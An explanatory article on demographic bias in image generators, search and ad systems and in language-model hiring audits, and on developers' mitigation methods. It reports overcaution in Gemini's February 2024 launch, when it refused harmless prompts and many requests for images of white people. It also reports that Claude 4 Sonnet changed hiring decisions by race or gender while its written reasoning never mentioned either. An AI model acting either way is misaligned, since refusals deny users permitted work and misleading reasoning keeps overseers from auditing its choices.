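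Across all 45 occupations, Kay and colleagues estimated that women would make up about 45% of the people pictured for a job held equally by men and women. They also found that the search results exaggerated each job's existing gender imbalance, though the evidence for this was weaker, falling just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both effects reduce the share of women pictured in jobs held mostly by men, but they roughly cancel out in jobs held mostly by women.

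Counting the people in pictures doesn't measure how the pictures portray them. Many of the women in the results for construction workers were models in skimpy costumes, so a page with exactly the right share of women could still demean them. When Kay and colleagues asked people to rate the pictures, they rated those showing the majority sex for a job as more professional, competent and trustworthy. The ratings can't show whether the pictures of the minority sex were worse or the raters held the stereotype themselves.

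Later audits covered other subjects. *Finding the white male* (2024) examined Google image searches for politicians and found more women in the pictures for countries where voters had elected more women. The results therefore partly reflect local reality, but this correlation could hold even if women's share of the pictures were too low everywhere. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) reviews several more audits. Searches for "person" favoured men, and general searches for people returned mostly young adults with light skin. A 2024 study by Guilbeault and colleagues found that gender bias was stronger in online images than in the accompanying text.

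Kay and colleagues described three options for a search engine: keep or exaggerate the stereotype, match the workforce, or move towards an even split. They declined to recommend one. People disagree about which is right or honest, but developers have to build something in the meantime.

### Changing the training images

A generator's defaults come largely from its training pictures, so one approach is to change those pictures. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a problem the company created when it removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. In tests with an earlier generator, the prompt "a ceo" produced more men than women before the filtering and almost only men afterwards.

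OpenAI suspected that the filter removed more images of women than of men because the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often. Captions supported this, since filtering cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had started out equally common, "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses. That shift is too small to explain why the generated images of CEOs became almost all male. The filter may have affected some kinds of picture much more than others.

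To correct this, the company gave some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. It trained a second program to estimate how likely a picture was to have come from the unfiltered collection rather than the filtered one. A picture with an estimated 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection got a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it counted as much as four copies. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original levels, and the generator behaved much more like one trained on the unfiltered collection.

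This corrected only the bias that filtering had added. The generator trained on unfiltered data had also favoured male CEOs, and OpenAI considered correcting the original data outside the scope of the work. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that, for the next version, the company relaxed the broad filters and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation. This kept more pictures in the training data and, according to the company, reduced the bias against generating women.

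### Re-ranking search results

A search engine can change the order of its results without changing its collection. Kay and colleagues tested how people would react by building pages of eight pictures with different proportions of men and women. People had no general preference for either sex, but they rated a page higher when it showed more of the sex that held most of the jobs in that occupation. A balanced page would therefore probably seem worse to users at first. Kay and colleagues thought the loss would be small if the added pictures looked equally professional, which depends on such pictures existing.

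*Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021) tried to remove the bias automatically. It modified CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, and measured the difference between the average scores of male and female pictures for the same job. On the pictures that Kay and colleagues had collected, the modified model reduced the average difference by 42%, from 0.0111 to 0.0064. The difference grew for "doctor" and "police officer", though it stayed below 0.01. These are differences in matching scores, so they don't show how many more women would appear on the first page of results.

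### Skin-tone scales

A developer has to measure the skin tones in its results before it can adjust their range. The older Fitzpatrick scale has six types and was designed to describe how the skin of mostly white patients reacts to the sun. The newer Monk Skin Tone Scale has ten tones and covers dark skin better. Google says the Monk scale helped widen the range of skin tones in Search and Photos, but it gives no figure for the change in its short account for developers.

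Measured skin tone is distinct from ethnicity and varies with lighting. Balestri cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background shifted a person's measured tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. In his own tests of two image generators, one produced darker skin than the other, averaging 5.1 against 3.5 for the prompt "a person". Yet face-analysis software classified about 96% of the people from both generators as white. Balestri suspects that blush and warm make-up on the women accounted for some of the difference in tone. A developer who checked only the average tone could therefore mistake the effect of make-up for ethnic diversity.

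### Adjusting what the user asked for

The quickest method is to add instructions to the user's prompt before it reaches the image generator, so that "a firefighter" sometimes becomes "a female firefighter" or "a Black firefighter". This doesn't require changing the training pictures or the generator.

OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a change of this general kind in 2022. It applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI said the technique works "at the system level", which is consistent with adding words to prompts but doesn't confirm that OpenAI did so.

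OpenAI's stated aim for the change was to "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". That population is a different reference distribution from the world's firefighters, few of whom are women. A set of images of firefighters that matched the general population would show women half the time, which would not be an accurate picture of the job.

OpenAI reported that after the change, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. That could mean a rise from 1% to 12% of users, or from 8% to 96%. OpenAI also asked users only whether the images were diverse, so a set could satisfy them and still be far from the makeup of the world's population, the reference that OpenAI had chosen.

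### Gemini in February 2024

Google ran into the main weakness of such interventions in February 2024. At the start of the month, it added image generation to its Gemini chatbot, using a generator called Imagen 2. Within three weeks, pictures that users had made with it were spreading on social media. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* lists Black versions of America's Founding Fathers, a woman as Pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era. Gemini also often refused requests for pictures of white people. Conservative commentators and others accused Google of bias against white people.

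Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people. On 23 February, Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained the failure on the company's behalf. The aim had been to serve users all over the world, so someone who asked for football players would probably want to see a range of people. Raghavan gave two causes for what went wrong:

- Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, and the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".
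- Gemini became far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

The first cause explains the images of the Founding Fathers. Gemini applied one reference distribution, a varied mix of people, even to requests that already implied who should appear. This mistake is easy to build into a system. A rule like the one OpenAI described, which applies when a prompt specifies no race or gender, would also apply to "a pope" unless another part of the system accounted for what the word implies.

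The second cause, general over-caution, only partly explains the refusals. It would explain why Gemini turned down harmless requests, but not why so many of the reported refusals involved white people. Raghavan wrote only that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group.

According to Raghavan, Gemini should have produced a range of people for an open request, exactly what the user asked for in a request such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", and an accurate picture for a request with a particular historical or cultural setting. These rules separate the cases that Gemini had confused, but they don't specify how wide the range should be for an open request. For football players, the range could match the demographics of the sport, the user's country or the world.

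Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to staff on 27 February that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias". He called this completely unacceptable and promised new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing, including attempts by testers to provoke bad results. Google confirmed the memo's authenticity to Hetzner (2024), who reported it in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*.

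Pichai hoped to relaunch the feature within weeks. It returned in late August 2024 with a newer generator, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users.

### How newer generators behave

Balestri tested a later Google model, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, in January 2026, alongside OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Each model received four prompts 400 times each, and software estimated the sex, race and age of the people in the 3,200 pictures. The prompts were as open as possible, with only the word "photorealistic" added. These are the percentages of pictures that showed women:

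| Prompt | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

No reference distribution is 99% women for "a person" or 99% men for "a human being." Pooling the two models gives 61.5% women, which looks fairly balanced but doesn't match the result from either one. An audit can also conclude little from a single wording, since the result changed from 8% to 72.5% between "an individual" and "someone."

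The software classified nearly all the people in both models' pictures as white (95.9% for Gemini and 96.9% for GPT). It found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 pictures. Nearly everyone looked like a young adult, with an average age of 26.5 in Gemini's pictures and 31.7 in GPT's.

Balestri suggests that Gemini's skew toward women may be an overcorrection by developers who wanted more diversity, and that GPT's skew toward men may be closer to its raw training data. Both explanations are guesses, since he could see only the outputs. The first also fits the racial results badly, because developers tuning for diversity would presumably have added people of other races too.

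The results look like the opposite of Gemini's behavior in February 2024, when it varied people's ethnicity even where that made no sense. But Balestri tested the models through Google's and Microsoft's developer APIs. The Gemini app could add instructions that the API doesn't, so the test can't show that Google abandoned its earlier goal for the app. Software's guesses about race are also uncertain, particularly for generated faces.

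Newer image generators don't reliably produce a more even mix of men and women. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures of people at work with four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of generators that anyone can download. From oldest to newest, the share of men was 77.0%, 77.3%, 81.0% and 70.1%. Women's share of the 20 occupations in the national workforce averages about 50%, so all four generations showed well short of the proportion of women expected from either the workforce or an even split.

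The newest of the four improved most on jobs held mainly by women, where the share of men in the images fell from 65.5% in the previous version to 45.2%. But 98% of the pilots it drew were men, compared with 80% to 88% in the earlier versions. Its results also varied more with the wording of the prompt.

Gupta and Brown made a smaller comparison with GPT-image-1, an OpenAI model from 2025, using five heavily stereotyped occupations. GPT-image-1 drew men 68.5% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models. They made only 100 pictures with it, all with the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the occupation.

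## How developers reduce bias in predictions, rankings and language models

Developers can reduce bias in systems that score or rank people by adjusting the data before training, changing the training itself, or adjusting the model's output afterwards. With a language model, they can also give it instructions in plain English or edit the signals inside it while it runs.

### Before training: reweighing

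Reweighing makes some training examples count for more than others, so that the outcome is equally common in every group. Each person gets this weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The top of the fraction is the share of people who would have that combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is the share who actually have it. In the earlier example comparing metrics, 500 of the 1,000 people in group A and 200 of the 1,000 in group B have the outcome. Half of the 2,000 people are in A and 35% of the 2,000 have the outcome, so people in A with the outcome would make up 17.5% of the total if group and outcome were unrelated. They actually make up 25%, so each gets a weight of 0.175 / 0.25 = 0.70.

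| | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, has the outcome | 500 | 0.70 | 350 |
| Group A, doesn't have it | 500 | 1.30 | 650 |
| Group B, has the outcome | 200 | 1.75 | 350 |
| Group B, doesn't have it | 800 | 0.81 | 650 |

Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 35%. The developer needs to know each person's group to calculate the weights, but the finished model can score new applicants without it.

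Equal base rates in the training data don't guarantee equal selection rates. Suppose a degree helps to predict the outcome, and people in group A are more likely to have a degree than people in group B with the same outcome. The model will give higher scores to people with degrees, so group A will still score higher on average.

Reweighing also assumes that the original base rates were misleading. The weights may undo some of the damage if prejudiced managers produced B's low rate, but they make the predictions worse if the rates were accurate. In that case, a model with no other information would give everybody a 35% chance, which is too low for A and too high for B.

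### During training: a penalty for gaps

Training normally searches for the model with the smallest prediction error. A developer can add a second term to what the computer minimises:

total = prediction error + λ × gap between the groups' scores

The number λ sets how much a gap matters compared with an error. Here are two invented models:

| | Prediction error | Gap | Total if λ = 0.1 | Total if λ = 1 |
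|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.410 | 0.500 |
| Model Y | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.422 | 0.440 |

Training selects X with the small penalty and Y with the large one. Y makes slightly more errors but treats the groups more alike. The mathematics doesn't determine which λ is right, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

Google's MinDiff is one such method and grew out of work that Beutel and colleagues published in 2019. They aimed to close gaps in false positive rates, which means comparing the groups' scores for people who don't have the outcome. As with reweighing, the model needs group data only during training. The developer still has to check the gap on new data, because it may close only for people in the training data.

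### After training: separate cut-offs

Hardt and colleagues, who proposed equalized odds, also showed how to reach it by adjusting a finished model's output. Developers can achieve equal opportunity just by setting a separate cut-off for each group. If a cut-off of 0.6 selects 80% of the suitable people in one group and 65% in another, the developer lowers the second group's cut-off until it also selects 80%.

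Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, and cut-offs alone may not equalize both rates, so the developer may have to add randomness. In the two-group example, the model finds 80% of true cases in each group, but its false positive rate is 20% in A and 5% in B. One solution is to keep the model's prediction for a random 80% of people in B, give another 16% an automatic yes and give the last 4% an automatic no. Both of B's rates then match A's. But as calculated earlier, only half of B's positive predictions are then right, and nothing has improved for anyone in A.

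Despite such drawbacks, large companies often choose to intervene after training. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, explain why LinkedIn did. Adjusting the output works with any model, so engineers can keep the adjustment when they replace the model. They can also apply it last, after other rules have changed the results, such as one that hides candidates who already work at the recruiter's company. Removing bias from the data or the training was harder, partly because many features act as proxies.

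### Trying remedies without demographic data first

Because separate cut-offs depend on group membership, they raise legal questions as well as ethical ones. LinkedIn's engineers have to try other remedies first. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues give privacy as one reason and the lack of clear legal procedures for using such data as another. The order is:

1. Look for the cause of the gap, for example by checking whether one group is missing from the data or whether a feature has no good reason to be there.
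2. Try fixes that don't use group membership when scoring people, such as better training data, a larger model or additional relevant features.
3. If those fail, use group membership in the least intrusive way that works, preferably by adjusting finished scores.
4. Test the change for harmful side effects, and launch it only if the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

The team applied these steps to People Also Viewed, the feature that had been underestimating women. These are some of the results on past data. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the model scores a successful recommendation above an unsuccessful one.

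| Remedy | Uses gender when scoring? | Remaining gap | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 13.3% | 65.1% |
| Fill in missing data with overall averages | No | 13.2% | 64.8% |
| Add a large set of ordinary features | No | 13.1% | 66.8% |
| Add the best features found by automated selection | No | 10.7% | 65.5% |
| Add gender as a feature | Yes | 2.8% | 65.0% |
| Recalibrate scores separately for men and women | Yes | 0% | 66.3% |

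Recalibration replaces each person's score with the success rate of people of the same gender who got that score. If women with a score of 0.30 succeed 35% of the time, their score becomes 0.35.

None of the remedies that ignored gender worked nearly as well as recalibration, so LinkedIn tested recalibration on the live site. The gap shrank there too, and members clicked on profiles or took other actions 2% more often. Because the change showed women's profiles to more people, the team also checked for unwanted attention. Women accepted 23.4% of connection requests, up from 20.3%, and reported slightly fewer of them. They replied to 30.6% of messages, down from 31.3%. These comparisons are approximate, because the same woman could appear with a corrected score to some viewers and an uncorrected one to others.

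This fix didn't make the model less accurate, because the unfairness came from predicting women's success badly. Critics often object that fairness fixes reduce accuracy, and the random answers in group B did, because the developer was forcing two error rates to match regardless of the effect on the predictions.

### Re-ranking recruiters' searches

In 2018, LinkedIn began reordering results in its search tool for recruiters so that the mix of men and women near the top matched the mix among all candidates who met the recruiter's criteria.

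The algorithm fills the list one place at a time. At every position, each group must have at least its share of the places so far, rounded down, and no more than its share rounded up. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it goes to the highest scorer from any group still under its maximum. Suppose 60% of the matching candidates are men and 40% are women:

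| Position | By score alone | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 0.95 | Man, 0.95 |
| 2 | Man, 0.93 | Man, 0.93 |
| 3 | Man, 0.91 | Woman, 0.89 |
| 4 | Man, 0.90 | Man, 0.91 |
| 5 | Woman, 0.89 | Woman, 0.85 |

Women's 40% share of the first three places is 1.2, so those places must include at least one woman. The first five must include two. The man who scored 0.90 drops to sixth.

LinkedIn tested this for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom got the re-ranked lists. The share of searches that met the minimum for both genders at every position rose from 33% to 95%. Geyik and colleagues also measured skew, the logarithm of a group's actual share of the top 100 divided by its target share. For whichever gender was worse off, the average went from −0.259 to −0.011. By the published formula, that gender went from about 77% of its target share to 99%. (The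 paper's own worked example seems to use a different base of logarithm, which would make the starting point about 55%.)

Neither the number of messages that recruiters sent nor the number that candidates answered positively changed by a statistically significant amount. LinkedIn then gave the re-ranked lists to every Recruiter user worldwide. The messaging data is good evidence that recruiters didn't find the lists less useful, but weaker evidence about the quality of eventual hires, which the published results don't cover.

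The re-ranker also takes the recruiter's criteria as given. If women make up only 20% of the people who meet those criteria, they get 20% of the places, even if the criteria exclude women who could do the job. Geyik and colleagues say the method achieves equal opportunity, but that depends on treating everyone who matches the search as qualified.

By 2023 LinkedIn was describing the re-ranker as an example of AI "targeted towards equitable outcomes", which it classes as product equity in its newer framework. It is unclear whether LinkedIn still runs the re-ranker in 2026.

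### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

Every method so far requires data on people's groups at some stage. LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its US members, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026). These members volunteered it in a survey, so they may differ from the others. The company tried to correct for this statistically. The corrected estimates showed the direction of a bias but did not reliably show its size, and LinkedIn would have had to redo the correction for every AI system.

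Protecting privacy can make bias harder to correct, because one way to do it is to deliberately record some people's answers wrongly. If a company randomly changes 20% of its records of members' gender, it can still calculate accurate averages because it knows how much error it added. But if it used those records to correct individual scores, one member in five would get the wrong correction. LinkedIn therefore accepts such data for measuring a gap but not for fixing one. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't knowingly give anyone a wrong score.

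### Meta's housing adverts

Meta, the owner of Facebook, used estimates of race in a system it built under a legal settlement. An advertiser can choose an evenly mixed audience and still reach mostly one group, because Meta's software decides who in that audience sees the advert, based partly on who seems likely to respond. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that this process discriminated in housing adverts. A court approved a settlement six days later, according to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, then the legal maximum, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

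*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's system works. The system calculates a target for each group, which is the group's share of all the adverts seen in the past 30 days by people who fit the advertiser's targeting. It then compares each target with the group's share of the showings of the advert in question. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences. If men and women each have a target of 50%, but 40% of the advert's showings have gone to men and 60% to women, the variance is (0.1 + 0.1) / 2, or 10%.

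To reduce the variance, the system changes the advertiser's bids. Whenever someone opens Facebook, adverts compete in an automatic auction on this basis:

total value = bid × estimated chance of a response + quality score

Suppose an advertiser bids 10 to show a housing advert to a man who has a 2% chance of clicking on it, and the advert has a quality score of 0.05. The advert's total is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25, so it loses to a rival with a total of 0.27. If men have seen too little of the advert, the system might multiply the bid by 1.2. This raises the total to 0.29, and the advert wins.

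The part of the system that adjusts bids has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to help. It receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance, but not anyone's sex or race. This may reduce the legal risk of using group membership directly. But *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as if it had used sex or race.

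Meta does need group data to measure the variance. It uses the sex that people state in their profiles and estimates race from surname and postcode. The settlement sets targets for the share of housing adverts that must stay within a given variance. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a review by a consulting firm, gives these figures for adverts shown at least 300 times between January and April 2024:

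| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 90.2% | 94.2% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.2% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 56.8% | 59.5% |

Meta met every target, though only narrowly on race. Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied, and Meta pays for the reviews. Using artificial data, the firm also found that the results depend on how sure Meta must be before it counts someone as a member of a race. It judged Meta's threshold of 50% reasonable.

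Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside Meta. They ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, including ones for golf, a hair product and university courses, and labelled one advert in each pair as a housing advert to switch the system on. Meta rejects housing adverts without the label but apparently accepts the label on other adverts. Each advert ran for a day on a budget of $20. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

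The researchers couldn't see Meta's target shares, so they estimated them by averaging the shares across the adverts that had the system switched on. This may make those adverts look closer to the target than they were, but the change is too large for this method to explain. The hair advert's audience was 60% to 65% Black without the system and 43% to 44% Black with it.

The system made distribution fairer, but adverts using it reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair advert, both groups saw less of it. Critics call this levelling down, meaning that the gap closes because the better-served group loses, while nobody gains. Imana and colleagues avoided this by dividing an advert's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

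The researchers also found gaps in the settlement itself. Its targets are based on showings rather than people, so an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. The targets also count every advert equally, however often it is shown. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings, so a company could leave most showings uncorrected and still meet an 81% target. The researchers didn't find that Meta does this.

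Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, where the settlement sets no targets. When the researchers labelled the hair advert as a job or credit advert, 55% to 60% of its audience was Black, much closer to the result with no correction. The test shows that the extension can be weak, but it used only one advert and three audiences, too few to estimate how weak the extension usually is.

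The Justice Department said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since then.

### Telling a language model not to discriminate

Developers influence how a language model treats groups mostly through post-training. Post-training can change a model's hiring decisions as well as its statements, but Hofmann and colleagues' work on dialect suggests that it may miss kinds of bias that the training examples don't cover.

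A company that uses someone else's model usually can't redo its post-training, so the easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. In one 2023 example, the user says it is "really important to me" that race, gender and age don't influence the decision. In early tests, such instructions nearly eliminated bias.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) checked whether this holds under more realistic conditions. They gave models résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

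The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. In Mistral Small, a model that anyone can download, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever the added details produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

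The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity from the text of Meta's careers page, so those phrases probably don't explain the direction of the gaps. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Reading the models' explanations one at a time didn't help to catch the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or gender changed, but neither appeared in its written reasoning.

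In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) also found that instructions did not consistently reduce gender bias in older models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. They told the models to uphold "diversity, equity, and inclusion", asked them to give reasons, or did both. Asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

Their measure of bias is flawed, however, because it reflects the strength of the statistical evidence that a gap exists rather than the size of the gap. With many thousands of answers, a test can detect even a tiny gap with near-certainty, so an instruction could halve the bias and hardly change the score. Karvonen and Marks measured the gaps directly, so their evidence is stronger. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

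### Editing a model's internal signals

Instead of asking a model to ignore race, a developer can try to remove the signal. As a language model reads text, it represents each piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates over many layers. Karvonen and Marks looked for the part of those lists that tracks race, and then did the same for gender:

1. Feed the model texts that differ only in the person's race, and average the activations for each group.
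2. Subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, much like the gender direction in word embeddings. The researchers also rescaled it, so that numbers that vary a lot anyway don't dominate.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along that direction, and find the midpoint.
4. While the model reads a real résumé, move every activation to the midpoint along that direction and leave the rest of it alone.

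In symbols, if v is an activation, u is the direction (scaled to length 1) and b is the midpoint, the edited activation is:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

This invented example uses activations of two numbers instead of thousands and leaves out the rescaling. If the group averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), the difference is (3, 4) and u is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie 7 and 2 units along u, so b is 4.5. A new activation of (6, 2) lies 5.2 units along u, which is 0.7 more than b. Subtracting 0.7 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (5.58, 1.44), which lies 4.5 units along u.

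The researchers tested this edit on four downloadable models in the realistic settings where instructions had failed. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black or mostly white university. Deleting names from résumés leaves such clues in place.

Gonen and Goldberg's work on word embeddings is a reason for caution, because most of the gender information could still be recovered after they removed one gender direction. Karvonen and Marks may also have left much of this kind of information in the model. But they tested whether the model's decisions still differed between groups, which matters more to an employer.

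After the edit, two of the models lost less than half a percentage point on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the two Gemma-3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. An earlier version of the edit, which set the signal to zero instead of the midpoint, left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers. MMLU also doesn't measure whether the edited models were still good at telling strong candidates from weak ones.

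The tests covered only Black and white candidates and only men and women, and the prompts generally lacked a detailed job description. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which an employer using GPT or Claude over the internet doesn't have. That employer would have to rely on the developer to make the edit. It can still test for bias by running paired résumés through the exact prompt it plans to use, since a result from a simpler prompt may not carry over.

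## Whether automated systems are more biased than people

An employer that finds a racial gap in its screening model's results can't tell from the gap alone whether to switch the model off, because the recruiters who would replace it may produce a larger one. Bloomberg titled a 2023 analysis of generated images "Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse." People who make that comparison may mean any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

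| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Larger gaps: the system treats groups more unequally than people do | People and the system deciding the same cases, with the same measure for both |
| Amplification: the output shows a stronger group pattern than the data | The same count in the training data and in the output |
| Repetition: many employers make the same biased decision about the same person | Decisions by several employers or systems about the same people |
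| Influence: the system makes its users more biased | An experiment that gives the system's advice to some people and not to others |

### Hiring audits that vary only the name

Most evidence on the size of gaps between groups comes from paired audits of hiring, in which researchers submit applications that are identical except for a cue to group membership and compare how often employers invite each group to the next stage. For large American employers, the best measurement is *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent more than 83,000 invented applications for entry-level jobs at 108 companies. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% with distinctively Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. On average, they contacted men and women equally often.

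Companies varied widely around these averages. The 20% of companies that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar audit on 14 language models. For each of 6,006 real job postings, they made four pairs of candidates who differed only in having a Black or a white name. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Thirteen of the models also took a version of the test that compared men's and women's names. These are some of the results:

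| | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 2.12 points for white names | 1.92 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | No clear gap | 5.80 points for women |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 3.01 points for Black names | 0.84 points for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 1.04 points for Black names | 2.12 points for women |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 1.60 points for Black names | 0.67 points for women |
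| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Large US employers (2019–2021) | 2.1 points for white names | No clear gap |

Of the 13 models released after 2023, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that newer post-training reversed an older preference for white names. That is plausible, but a single model from 2023 isn't enough to establish how models from that year generally behaved.

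They also say GPT-3.5's racial gap was larger than the human gap, which they give as 1.6 points. But the main estimate of the human gap by Kline and colleagues is 2.1 points, which is equal to the model's gap.

Even that tie depends on the measure. GPT-3.5 said yes to 91% of candidates, while employers contacted only 24%, so the same gap in points means different things:

| | Large US employers | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
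|---|---|---|
| Gap in callback rates | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| How many fewer callbacks Black names got | 8% | 2% |
| How many more rejections Black names got | 3% | About 27% |

The employers are nearly four times as biased as the model if bias is measured by callbacks, but the model is about nine times as biased as the employers if it is measured by rejections. Both calculations are correct. However, the model passes 91% of applicants, and an employer with few interview slots would have to make it more selective, which could change the gap.

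Names can also affect a model's answers when its average racial gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a racial gap of 0.16 points, but it gave different answers for otherwise identical candidates in 2,803 of 24,024 pairs, or 12%. About half of those differences favored each group. Two white names might sometimes have produced different answers too, so race may not explain all of these differences.

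The later models did worse on gender than the average employer. Ten of the 12 favoured women, whereas Kline and colleagues ruled out an average gap among employers of more than about 0.6 points in either direction. Most of the models' gaps were below one point, which is small compared with the differences between companies, but Claude 3 Haiku's gap was about twice the standard deviation between companies.

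The prompts in this audit were short, and longer ones may produce larger gaps. When Karvonen and Marks added a real company's details to their prompts, three leading models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. That is roughly three to four times the gap among large employers, and in the opposite direction.

### Stated race, sex and disability

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status near the top of the résumé instead of relying on names, which are an indirect cue. They tested 20 post-trained models and nine raw ones in 177 occupations that cover nearly half of American employment. A model had to choose between two résumés with different qualifications, and it did this 70,800 times. The researchers then used a regression to separate the effect of each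 group from the effects of education, experience and skills.

The table compares the post-trained models with human employers. Each figure shows how much more or less often a group succeeded than equally qualified candidates outside it. The international figures come from a review of 169 field experiments. The American figures come from individual studies or reviews that more closely match the models' task.

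| Group | Post-trained models | Employers, international | Employers, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black candidates | +9% | −32% | −26% in a review of 24 experiments, −8% in Kline and colleagues |
| Women | +13% | +4% | About 0% in Kline and colleagues |
| Disabled candidates | −6% | −41% | −26% in one experiment |

The result for disabled candidates is the most favourable to the models. On average, the models penalised these candidates much less than employers did, and some models favoured them.

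On race, the models favored Black candidates, whereas both human baselines showed bias in the opposite direction. The models' bias was much smaller than the international figure but about the same size as that of large American employers, so the choice of baseline greatly affects the comparison.

The models' preference for women was larger than the employers' under either baseline. Wang and colleagues equate it with about one more year of education. It also grew with the occupation's hourly wage.

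The employers and models in these comparisons read different résumés, and field experiments usually signal race with a name rather than stating it. A model that reads an explicit statement of race may treat it as a sensitive subject, but might not do so with a name. The gap between the models' figures and the employers' therefore reflects differences between the tests as well as between people and models.

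Wang and colleagues also compared ten post-trained models with their raw versions. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the raw models' effects were small. The advantage for women, for example, rose from under 3% to about 13%.

Qualifications also had almost no effect on the models' choices before post-training. Post-training increased the weight on every qualification by 235% to 352%, so demographic effects grew partly because the models were no longer choosing nearly at random. Relative to the weight on qualifications, the preferences for women and Black candidates grew moderately, while the penalty for disability shrank. After post-training, a disabled candidate would need less extra education to offset the penalty than before.

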